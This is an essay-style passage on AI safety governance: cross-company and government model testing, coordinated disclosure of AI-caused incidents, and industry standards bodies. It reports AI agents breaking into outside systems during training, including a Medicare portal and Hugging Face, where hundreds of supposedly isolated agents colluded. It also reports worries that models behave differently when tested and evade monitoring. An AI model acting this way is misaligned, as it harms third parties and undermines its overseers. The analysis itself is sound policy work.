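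For a limit based on danger, the stronger set-up is the better guide because attackers will use whichever set-up works best, but the developer usually knows best which one that is. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the official harness understated Sol's ability. A higher score was good publicity for OpenAI, but the company would have a reason to stay quiet if a higher score could keep its model off the market.

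### Companies testing each other

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of the external filters on its models so that the tests could run. The companies mostly tested for harmful tendencies, such as helping a user commit a crime, rather than for maximum ability.

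Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) reported Anthropic's half of the exercise in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*. They used a version of Claude to hold thousands of simulated conversations with the models and another copy to grade the conversations, usually without telling it which model it was grading. Overall, they found o3 and o4-mini at least as well behaved as Anthropic's own models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with misuse, including giving advice on planning terrorist attacks, often after a simple, direct request. Every model except o3 showed some sycophancy, telling users what they wanted to hear, and some came to endorse a simulated user's delusions.

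OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models were strong at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but weaker than o3 and o4-mini at resisting some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On questions meant to tempt models into making things up, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made up more answers. Which result is safer depends on how the scorer weighs a false answer against no answer.

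The exercise found weaknesses but also showed how hard it is to test a rival's model fairly. Anthropic ran many of its tests in a text-only harness it had built for Claude. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors in using tools in about 6 percent of all transcripts, almost certainly because the set-up was unfamiliar to them. In a separate test of covert sabotage, the Claude models succeeded far more often than OpenAI's, which made them look much more dangerous. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to their own software, which didn't preserve the models' hidden reasoning between turns.

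OpenAI had a similar problem with grading. Its automatic grader gave the Claude models slightly lower marks than o3 and o4-mini on one set of jailbreaks, but after checking many of the errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that the grader had caused most of the gap. In one case, a simulated landlord wanted a polite way to turn away families, old people and disabled tenants. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which told him to apply the same lawful criteria to everyone.

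Neither company claimed to offer an exact comparison. Both tested models that were already on sale, so the tests couldn't have delayed a dangerous release. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon afterwards, alleging that OpenAI had broken the terms of service by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic hoped that such testing would become regular. Bowman and colleagues expected it to remain a small part of Anthropic's work because it takes so much organising, and thought that publishing the tests for anyone to use would scale better.

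In 2026 the companies discussed a legally binding successor. Under the terms relayed in Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each would again have had access only to the other's commercial models, not to unreleased ones, and would have promised not to keep the other's data. Accounts of the outcome conflict. The headline of The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggests that the two came close. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* described the talks as still under way, while Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had failed at the contract stage. None of these accounts reports a signed agreement.

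### Governments testing together

The governments' network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and later dropped "safety" from its name. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The United Kingdom coordinates its work, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

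Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have run three joint exercises, mainly to find out how the method of testing affects the result. In the first, in November 2024, they documented and compared their approaches. They also ran one model on two testing platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see how well the tools worked together. The lessons they drew were about procedure rather than the model's safety.

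Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, in February 2025, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) wanted to know whether results change with the language, and how AI graders compare with human ones. Both questions matter in practice when one country accepts another's tests, because a model that has passed in English may behave differently in Swahili, and a grader that works well in one language may misjudge answers in another.

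In OpenAI's tests, Claude models sometimes resisted harmful requests translated into less common languages such as Guarani, but apparently only because they didn't understand them. A tester who counted harmful answers would have recorded this lack of understanding as safety. A later model with better Guarani could then fail the same test, even if its developer hadn't weakened any safeguards.

The third exercise, in July 2025, was on AI agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025). UK AISI names nine participants, every current member except the United States, where most of the leading Western developers are based.

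The *Best Practice* guidance, which followed in July 2026, is detailed and sensible. It recommends that testers use the same grading criteria for every model, check AI graders against human graders, run each item several times, and keep full logs with all their settings. It also recommends that they adjust prompts on one set of questions and report results only from another. But on harnesses, safeguards and scoring rules, it mostly tells testers to choose according to their purpose and record what they chose. Two countries could therefore follow it faithfully and still disagree about the same model, though they could find out why.

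Its scope is also narrow, because the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science left out agents, attempts to break safeguards, studies of how much a model helps a novice, and the interpretation of results. These areas matter most for deciding whether a model like Astra is too dangerous. Agents are especially hard to compare. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds many new sources of variation.

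The two best-known public testers have very different budgets. The US centre, CAISI (now CAISSI), receives $10 million a year. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, at around $80 million. In April the US centre's director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of its parent institute is now acting director. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely particular models perform.

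Both institutes still need developers' consent to test models before release. The White House finalised a framework for the voluntary US scheme in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That makes it hard for other countries to adopt the American method.

### Who should do the testing

Companies have better access because they can examine a model throughout training, read its private reasoning and check how it behaves in internal use. This matters because models may act differently when they recognise a test. METR noticed that Sol often reasoned about the test environment, and warned that future models might seem better behaved only because they had learned to evade monitoring. It thinks a conventional test before release can't rule this out, since the tester would need deep access to the developer's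 internal systems.

This is a strong argument for involving the company, but not for letting it decide the result. A developer can give outsiders access, as OpenAI agreed to do in November when it said four outside evaluators could work with some of its internal systems. A company that knows its own models well may also not know how to test a rival's, as Anthropic's trouble with tool use showed. Companies are faster than public bodies, but partly because they are free to improvise, for example by surveying 16 colleagues when a test stops working.

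Public testers are supposed to offer independence and comparability, but their independence is open to question, at least in the United States. Two former officials told AP that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics fear that political pressure could change or suppress its findings. Supporters reply that the connection could bring the centre more influence and money. A government that wants its own companies to beat foreign rivals has reasons to test them leniently, so other countries may trust its results no more than the companies' own.

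Comparability is a stronger argument for public testing. One public tester can run every company's models with the same tasks and scoring rule, which no developer has much reason to do. OpenAI accepted this after the 2025 exercise, when it named standardisation as an area where CAISI and UK AISI add particular value. The obvious objection is cost. At ARC Prize's prices, testing one model, Astra, on one benchmark at all six reasoning settings with both harnesses cost about $360,000, or 3.6 percent of CAISI's annual budget.

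It would therefore make sense for public institutes and developers to divide the work. The institutes, preferably several together, would write the test procedure and keep the questions secret until the test. Developers would run most of the tests in facilities that the institutes control, and hand over complete logs. The institutes would then repeat a sample of the tests themselves. They would include runs with the strongest set-up they could find, because a developer has little reason to look for it once a high score can block a release. Any legal limit would have to specify the whole procedure, including how it treats cheating, since "no more than 50 hours" has no fixed meaning without that procedure.

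Even then, testers could agree and still be wrong about the model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside a test's specific settings. So regulators would still need to watch what models do after release.

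## Warning those affected and repairing flaws across a border

In two of the best-known AI incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' computers while the company was still training or testing the agents. A regulator that watched models only after release would have missed both. When this happens, someone has to notice the break-in, work out who owns the computers and tell the owner, who may be in another country and have no dealings with the developer.

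Security researchers already have a procedure for a closely related problem. In *coordinated disclosure*, someone who finds a flaw tells the owner of the flawed system privately, and publishes only after the owner has had time to repair it. The work has six steps:

1. Find the flaw.
2. Verify that it is real, and how serious it is.
3. Identify the owner, meaning whoever is able to repair it.
4. Warn that owner.
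5. Repair the flaw.
6. Publish, so that users can protect themselves and other developers can learn from it.

Many researchers set a deadline for publishing a flaw, because publishing too early helps attackers and waiting too long leaves users unaware of the danger. The CERT Coordination Center, a response team at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes 45 days after it receives a report. Google's Project Zero gives owners 90 days.

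This procedure is designed for flaws that someone might use. In an incident, someone has already used one, so the owner needs to be told at once, even if no repair is ready, to find out what the intruder saw or changed.

Four cases from 2026 went through the steps in very different ways.

| | WeChat | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Find** | 23 July | By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in | By 16 July, after an attack on 11–13 July | Date not public |
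| **Verify** | First working attack 30 July; Tencent confirms severity 4 September | 15 September | 20 July, when OpenAI links the attack to its own agents | Details not public |
| **Identify the owner** | Tencent | Services Australia | Hugging Face | No single owner |
| **Warn** | 24 July | 10 September | No warning from OpenAI before Hugging Face went public | US government told privately; public warning 2 December |
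| **Repair** | 21–28 August | Portal taken offline 15 September | OpenAI moves to contain its agents from 20 July | Under way, and likely to take years |
| **Publish** | 8 September, without technical details | Late September | 16 July; full reports 26 August | 2 December, in part |

### WeChat

The WeChat repair is the closest of the four to the standard procedure. Calif's engineers reported the flaw to Tencent one day after learning of it, before they had built a working attack. WeChat then blocked Calif's accounts for four days. Calif gives no reason for the block, but it may have been an automatic reaction to the firm's testing, since a researcher checking a flaw can look a lot like an attacker to the software's owner.

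Calif says its team found the flaw and wrote a first working attack in about two days, then built the worm, which spreads from phone to phone, in one more week. But in its own timeline, the first attack worked seven days after the engineers learned of the flaw, and the finished demonstration came 12 days after that, on 11 August. Calif may have counted only working time, and the blocked accounts probably delayed it by a few days. Even by the timeline's dates, a small team had a complete attack 17 days before Tencent's block protected every user.

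Tencent released new versions of the app on 21 August. By 28 August, 35 days after the report, Calif had confirmed that a change on Tencent's servers stopped the attack for everyone. Calif sent its full analysis only on 3 September, and Tencent agreed the next day that an attacker could have used the flaw to run commands. Tencent therefore made the repair before it had finished verifying the problem. In a statement reported in The Standard's *China's WeChat makes fix after US firm shows AI hack risk*, the company said that users did not need to update the app and that it had no evidence of anyone exploiting the flaw. Outsiders can't easily check the claim about exploitation, because Tencent holds the server records.

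According to i24NEWS's *في غضون ساعات فقط.. الصين تواجه تهديدًا خطيرًا وقاتلًا*, an Arabic report that draws on the New York Times, Calif hurried to inform the White House as well as Tencent. If officials heard in July or early August, the US government knew of a way into China's main messaging app before Tencent had closed it. Zhao Minghao, who studies the United States at Fudan University in Shanghai, compared the power to disable a platform of that size to a new kind of nuclear weapon. People in China could reasonably see the warning as a threat, even though it looked like a favour to people in California.

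### The Medicare portal

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament in November. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent tried unsuccessfully to get non-public data from one health agency. It then broke into a Medicare statistics portal run by another agency, Services Australia, and retrieved non-public data there. The break-in happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in California.

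OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in by the Australian calendar, or 84 counting from the Californian date.

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an address where the public can report security problems. OpenAI wrote as an outside researcher would, although its own agent had been the intruder. Staff at Services Australia read the message almost 36 hours later in a routine daily check. They began validating the report after the weekend, confirmed it on 15 September, rated the impact "low" and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute heard on 19 September, nine days after the email.

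The portal went offline 88 days after the break-in. OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 29 to tell the agency, and the portal stayed online for five more days after that. A better contact address could have saved most of the last five days, and a reporting deadline could have saved most of the 29. Neither would have shortened the first 54, because a deadline that runs from awareness starts only when the company discovers the breach. A developer that reviews its records less thoroughly will also discover fewer incidents and so have fewer to report. Any reporting duty therefore needs to come with a duty to monitor.

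OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties immediately and is reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. The company found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

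The Australian government wanted control over publicity too. The agency's head of information security planned to ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement, and ministerial staff worried that the company would go public first. A short delay can be justified while staff check for further damage. But an agency whose portal has just failed also has a reason to avoid embarrassment, so letting the government decide when to disclose doesn't guarantee that the public will hear sooner.

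### Hugging Face

The victim, Hugging Face, is a US company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world, and it knew about the attack before OpenAI did. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI had the best records of what had happened, but it did not find until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that a large group of its own agents had probably carried it out.

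METR's investigation, published on 26 August, explains part of what OpenAI had missed. About 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had been exchanging messages during a hacking evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI later paused some of its training.

The two companies share a country, a language and a legal system, so distance and diplomacy can't explain the week of ignorance. The case also shows why publication matters even when the victim has already dealt with the attack. The review that followed led OpenAI to the Australian breach, which Services Australia had not detected. If Hugging Face and OpenAI had settled the matter privately, OpenAI might still have searched its records, but it would have been under much less pressure to do so.

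### The encryption warning

On 2 December three US agencies announced that American AI companies had "disclosed discoveries that impact the security of some cryptography currently in use". In the statement, published by the US National Security Agency, they urged industry and government to upgrade quickly. The same day, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the advice in a two-sentence statement, OpenAI's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*. Post-quantum cryptography is encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. The government issued the warning, based on the AI companies' discoveries, though people often describe it as a warning from companies.

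The agencies said from the start that there was no "immediate and widespread threat". CNA reported that the White House repeated this on 3 December, after officials had met companies that had signed its accord on AI. Anyone who saw only the White House statement could easily have mistaken it for a retreat.

The undisclosed discoveries were also easy to confuse with some published ones. On 30 November, Anthropic had released papers on the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards. It had first shown drafts to outside cryptographers, according to ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), and it said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems. Outside experts agreed, according to *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), an analysis by a privacy and security specialist. The alarm was about different findings, which the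 government says companies disclosed privately and which nobody has released.

Tencent could protect every WeChat user with one change to its own servers. Nobody can fix encryption that way, because it is built into countless products from different makers around the world. Everyone who runs those products has to help with the repair, so somebody has to announce the problem before the repair is done. The agencies tried to tell people what to do without revealing the flaw.

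That caused a good deal of confusion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, posted a short statement late on 3 December that named no algorithm. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, posted that his company had been briefed, that it was "a big deal" and that he could not yet give all the details (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic, Apple Join Call For Encryption Overhaul On AI Threat*, 2026). Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, said people were reading too much into the advice. Experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly (Geller, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, 2026).

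The secrecy was also incomplete. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators of classified and military networks to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. One cryptographer used that list to infer which kind of encryption the hidden discovery affected. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, said a reliable source had told him that one widely used standard was "broken", though cryptographers use that word differently from most people.

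There is a strong case for withholding the method of an attack while most systems remain exposed, but a weaker one for withholding which types of encryption to replace first, since expert guesses were circulating within two days and organisations need that information to plan. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that cost more and take down important systems, but CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* quotes the view that "the labs disclosed responsibly, and the U.S. government moved fast". Both could be right, because a private disclosure can go well and still leave the public poorly warned.

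A government that receives such a disclosure also has a conflict of interest, since its spies may want to use the flaw that its defenders want to repair. The US government weighs these interests through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics of encryption. He asks whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses, but offers no evidence that it did. The answer affects how far users in other countries can trust a warning without details from a foreign intelligence agency.

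### What the law requires

China has the most direct rule on flaws. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in its own software or network equipment has had two days to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In the WeChat case, Tencent's deadline was 26 July if the two days began when Calif's report arrived. Calif's timeline doesn't mention a report to the ministry, but Calif might not have known about one. The case is therefore a weaker example of two companies solving a problem without any state, because Chinese law entitled the government to learn of the flaw within days. As in the United States, the officials who receive such reports could use them for attack as well as defence.

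The Chinese rule also forbids anyone to give unpublished details of a flaw to a foreign organisation or person other than the product's maker. A Chinese counterpart of Calif could lawfully warn Apple about a flaw in an iPhone, but could not warn the US cybersecurity agency. A finder who warns the maker may still be penalised. In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a very widely used piece of software, to the American foundation behind it. The ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well.

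The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers makers of software and connected devices sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, one day after OpenAI's email to Services Australia. When a maker learns that a malicious actor is exploiting a flaw in its product, it must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The Act sets similar early deadlines for severe incidents that affect a product's security. The duty to report flaws doesn't apply to those nobody has exploited, so it wouldn't have applied to the WeChat flaw if Tencent's account is correct.

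Two other sets of rules apply specifically to AI developers. The EU Code of Practice gives signatories two days to tell the European Commission's AI Office about a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Its definition is narrow, mostly requiring death, injury or catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

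The table below applies each deadline to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, by which date OpenAI had certainly recorded it.

| Rule | Deadline | Due date | OpenAI's email came | Would the rule have applied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours (early warning) | 13 August | 28 days later | No. The duties had not begun, and OpenAI did not make the portal |
| China's rule on flaws | 2 days | 14 August | 27 days later | No. It covers a company's own products in China |
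| EU Code of Practice | 5 days (serious cybersecurity breach) | 17 August | 24 days later | Doubtful. The model was internal, the harm was outside the EU, and the breach may not count as "serious" |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | 27 August | 14 days later | Almost certainly not. Nobody died or suffered injury, and the harm was far from catastrophic |

OpenAI would have missed all of these deadlines, though it probably wasn't bound by any of them. Meeting them wouldn't have solved the problem either, because the reports would have gone to officials in Europe, Beijing or Sacramento, and none of the four rules would have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.

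Australian law did not fill the gap, because its main duties to report breaches fall on the organisation that holds the data or runs the system, which here was the victim. A government taskforce is examining whether OpenAI broke any law, but officials thought it unlikely, according to The Insider, a Russian news site citing the Australian broadcaster ABC. Rebecca Johnson, an expert on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026) that Australia had "no federal oversight of AI models".

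When a developer learns that its model has entered someone else's system without permission, it should have to tell the owner and the owner's national response team within a day or so, and send the details later. No rule yet requires this, but the Cyber Resilience Act already uses similar stages, and Kwon's remark about partial information supports the same approach. OpenAI says it would accept mandatory reporting of breaches.

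### A line between Washington and Beijing

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on 25 September, along with a wider dialogue on AI, Axios reported. The channel came too late for the WeChat repair, and it would not have helped Australia, which is not a party to it. It also gives the two governments a way to talk but does not require companies to report by a certain date.

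Contact between governments would be most clearly useful in a kind of case that isn't publicly known to have happened. Suppose an American company's agent, while looking for health statistics, broke into a Chinese ministry instead of an Australian agency. Chinese officials might well take it for an American intelligence operation. The company could explain what its agent had been doing, but it could not speak for the US government, and Beijing would have little reason to believe it. A message from the US government on the first day, followed by the company's records, would be more convincing than either alone.

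Such a channel works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after US forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Officials will face the same temptation to stay silent about AI incidents, since answering can look like admitting fault. Governments could make the channel more reliable by using it routinely for minor incidents, so that a call is not itself a sign of crisis.

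### When private warnings stop being enough

Private warning worked for WeChat because one company owned the flawed software, could repair it centrally, and wanted to. Critics of company-led action argue that these conditions will become rarer as AI improves.

First, the number of flaws is changing. The intelligence and cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand expect advanced AI hacking abilities to become broadly available within a year, even though companies restrict access to them. The agencies cite no specific classified evidence for this, according to CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away*. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, also expects malicious actors to have frontier models in the near term, and calls for more institutions inside and outside government.

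Finding a flaw may soon take the least work of the six steps. If an AI system reports 1,000 possible flaws and a specialist needs two hours to verify each one, verification alone takes 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Large companies can hire people for this, but often the volunteers who maintain free software can't, and their software is part of many commercial products. Calif argues that AI also helps defenders find and fix flaws faster, which is probably true of writing the repair. But owners still have to test a repair and get it to users, and Tencent, one of the world's richest technology companies, needed five weeks to deal with a single flaw.

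The number of relationships also grows. If 12 developers each want a reliable contact in each of 22 governments, they need 12 × 22 = 264 relationships, each with an address that someone reads, a common language and an understanding about secrecy. If all the developers and governments join one shared scheme instead, each needs only one link to it, for a total of 12 + 22 = 34. Adding another government would then require one new link instead of 12 new relationships.

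This arithmetic supports a shared scheme less strongly than it seems to, because the 264 relationships don't all need to be active at once and a company can often look up an address when it needs one. OpenAI found an address for Services Australia, but it also needed someone on duty who would recognise the message as an incident and know whom to call. A shared scheme could provide that person. But a central office that collected details of unrepaired flaws would attract thieves and spies, so it would be safer for the scheme to pass on only contacts and short alerts, and leave the technical details to the developer and the owner.

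Developers can't fix every copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. If users find a way round the safeguards of a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can change the model for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version, but it can't recall the copies already downloaded and may not know who has them. Incidents are also harder to trace. OpenAI eventually found the Medicare breach because it had records of its agents' work. A developer has no such records when a stranger runs its model on a private computer, and the victim may be the only person able to notice the incident.

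The last condition is that the owner is willing to fix the flaw. An owner may ignore a warning, threaten the person who sent it, or use the information to attack others who have the same flaw. If the owner doesn't reply, the finder can publish the flaw after a deadline, which puts pressure on a company that cares about its customers. The threat of publication is weak against a government that would like to use the flaw itself. In that case the finder may do better to warn the possible victims first. But a flaw in a common product could affect millions of people in dozens of countries, and no private firm can reach them all discreetly.

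### Cooperation without a treaty

Supporters of company-led action can reply that the security field has handled growth of this kind before without a treaty. After a worm disabled a large part of the early internet in November 1988, the United States set up the response team at Carnegie Mellon. Other countries and companies created their own teams, and in 1990 some of these teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), which now has more than 700 member teams. Since 1999, researchers have also used a common numbering system for flaws, so people in different countries know they are discussing the same one. Disclosure deadlines also grew out of practice.

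This is a good reason to think that companies can warn each other before governments agree on what safety means. Like Calif and Tencent, the teams already agreed on what they were trying to prevent. Their example also suggests that the shared scheme in the arithmetic above could start by extending an existing network, with a contact for AI incidents at each developer and each national team.

But companies had help from governments. The US Defense Department paid for the first team, and many national teams are public bodies. The US government also funds the numbering system, whose contract nearly lapsed in April 2025 before officials extended it. Politics has affected the network too. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members, which cut formal ties with teams in Russia, where many attacks begin.

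The older norms also assume that warnings come from helpful outsiders. An AI developer whose agent has broken into a foreign system would be warning about harm it caused itself, and it has legal and commercial reasons to delay. Professional custom puts little pressure on a company in that position, so a legal duty to report matters more for incidents than for flaws. Each government can write that duty into its own law. Governments would also have to remove legal obstacles to sharing. For example, China bans giving unpublished flaws to foreign bodies, which would keep Chinese researchers from reporting them to any shared scheme based abroad.

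## Getting rival companies to keep a common rule

Warning a victim may embarrass a developer somewhat, but testing every model for an extra month puts it at a much greater disadvantage, because a rival that skips the month can reach customers first. All the developers might prefer that everyone test for longer, and each might still be tempted to cut its own testing short.

Suppose, for illustration, that breaking the rule earns a company $200 million and that the others have a one-in-four chance of noticing. Cheating is unprofitable on average only if the penalty exceeds $800 million, since a quarter of $800 million is $200 million. If the chance of noticing rises to four in five, the penalty only has to exceed $250 million. The penalty could be a fine, lost customers, or expulsion from a group that customers trust. The agreements that AI companies have made with one another so far do little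 to raise either the chance of detection or the penalty.

### From single pledges to shared commitments

A pledge that a company makes on its own, such as its safety framework, is the weakest instrument. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause without breaking any contract, and its rivals had no standing to object.

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made the same promises, and four more joined later. The signatories came from the United States, Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China, making this the widest cross-border agreement between AI companies. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. If a company could not keep a model below its thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". But every company sets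 its own thresholds, so one that sets them very high can keep its promise without changing anything. Nobody has the job of checking compliance. Anthropic's change of policy seems to conflict with the promise not to develop, but the commitments don't name anyone to decide whether it does.

The Frontier Model Forum is more substantial because it has staff and regular work. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to make it easier to share information about flaws in models or their safeguards, threats from people trying to misuse them, and worrying new capabilities. A company that discovers a way round its own safeguards can now warn rivals whose models may have the same weakness. This is useful and requires little sacrifice from members, which is probably why they agreed to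 it. The agreement doesn't commit anyone to test for longer or delay a release. Information is also shared only among members, so Services Australia would not have learned through the Forum about the agent in its Medicare portal.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body that would go further, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were already discussing such a body before Amodei called on the industry to coordinate in September 2026. etnet's *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported from Hong Kong that their working group had met repeatedly since July. OpenAI publicly confirmed the work on 15 September, and on 24 September The Information reported the tentative name and that the companies hoped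 to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027.

The fullest account of that report is by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. It gives SAFA four functions:

- supporting tests by outsiders before a company releases a model
- writing rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how each company must carry out the voluntary promises it has already made
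- setting the qualifications for independent auditors

The third function would do the most to make promises enforceable, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has kept a promise to "test before release" until someone specifies which tests, on which version of the model, and how long before release.

The companies originally hoped for a body with federal oversight, and the White House drafted an executive order. 李 reports that the effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. Both explanations could be true, since the two executives may have influenced officials. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government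 did anything more, so SAFA's independence from government is partly the government's choice. Altman has said that the leading laboratories must set up such a body even without Washington's support.

In September, the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members thought that the US government's testing centre lacked resources and wanted to supplement its testing, but nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. The membership rules were also undecided. SAFA would write the benchmarks used to decide which models need assessment, and the planners did not expect Meta or many developers of open-weight models to be in the first round. Those companies could come under the standards later if their models became capable enough, though it is hard to see how SAFA could compel a company that had never joined. Stan notes that reports of the plan had not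 described any enforcement powers. The planners modelled SAFA on FINRA, the self-regulator for US brokers, but a public regulator oversees FINRA.

The choice of leaders will affect how independent SAFA looks. The companies had approached Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Other names under discussion included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran science policy in the Biden White House. Two possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises the government's testing centre. The organisers had not contacted everyone on the list. Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, so a rival outside the group could reasonably object to his appointment, even though his expertise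 is not in doubt.

As far as press reports show, the companies had not announced a launch by early December, but they had made promises elsewhere. In November ten companies and six governments, including those of France and Canada, backed a "Paris call" under which the companies would allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* points out that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce this. The principles that King Charles III presented on 4 December include a shared responsibility for "foreseeable harms", but their backers did not intend them to shape regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

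After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced deadlines for the six companies that signed the White House accord in September. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The three SAFA companies are therefore due to choose their auditors before SAFA has said what qualifications an auditor needs. If SAFA later sets a demanding standard, it may have to reject auditors that its own founders have already hired.

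| | Seoul commitments | Frontier Model Forum | White House accord | Paris call | SAFA (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder |
| **Anthropic** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founder |
| **Google** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Founder |
| **Meta** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Not expected at first |
| **Cohere** | Yes | No | No | Yes | No role reported |
| **Mistral** | Yes | No | No | Yes | No role reported |

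Only OpenAI and Anthropic appear in every column. Other companies that joined the broad, loose agreements are missing from the narrower ones. No agreement yet combines wide membership with outside checks and a penalty.

### Whether companies keep their promises

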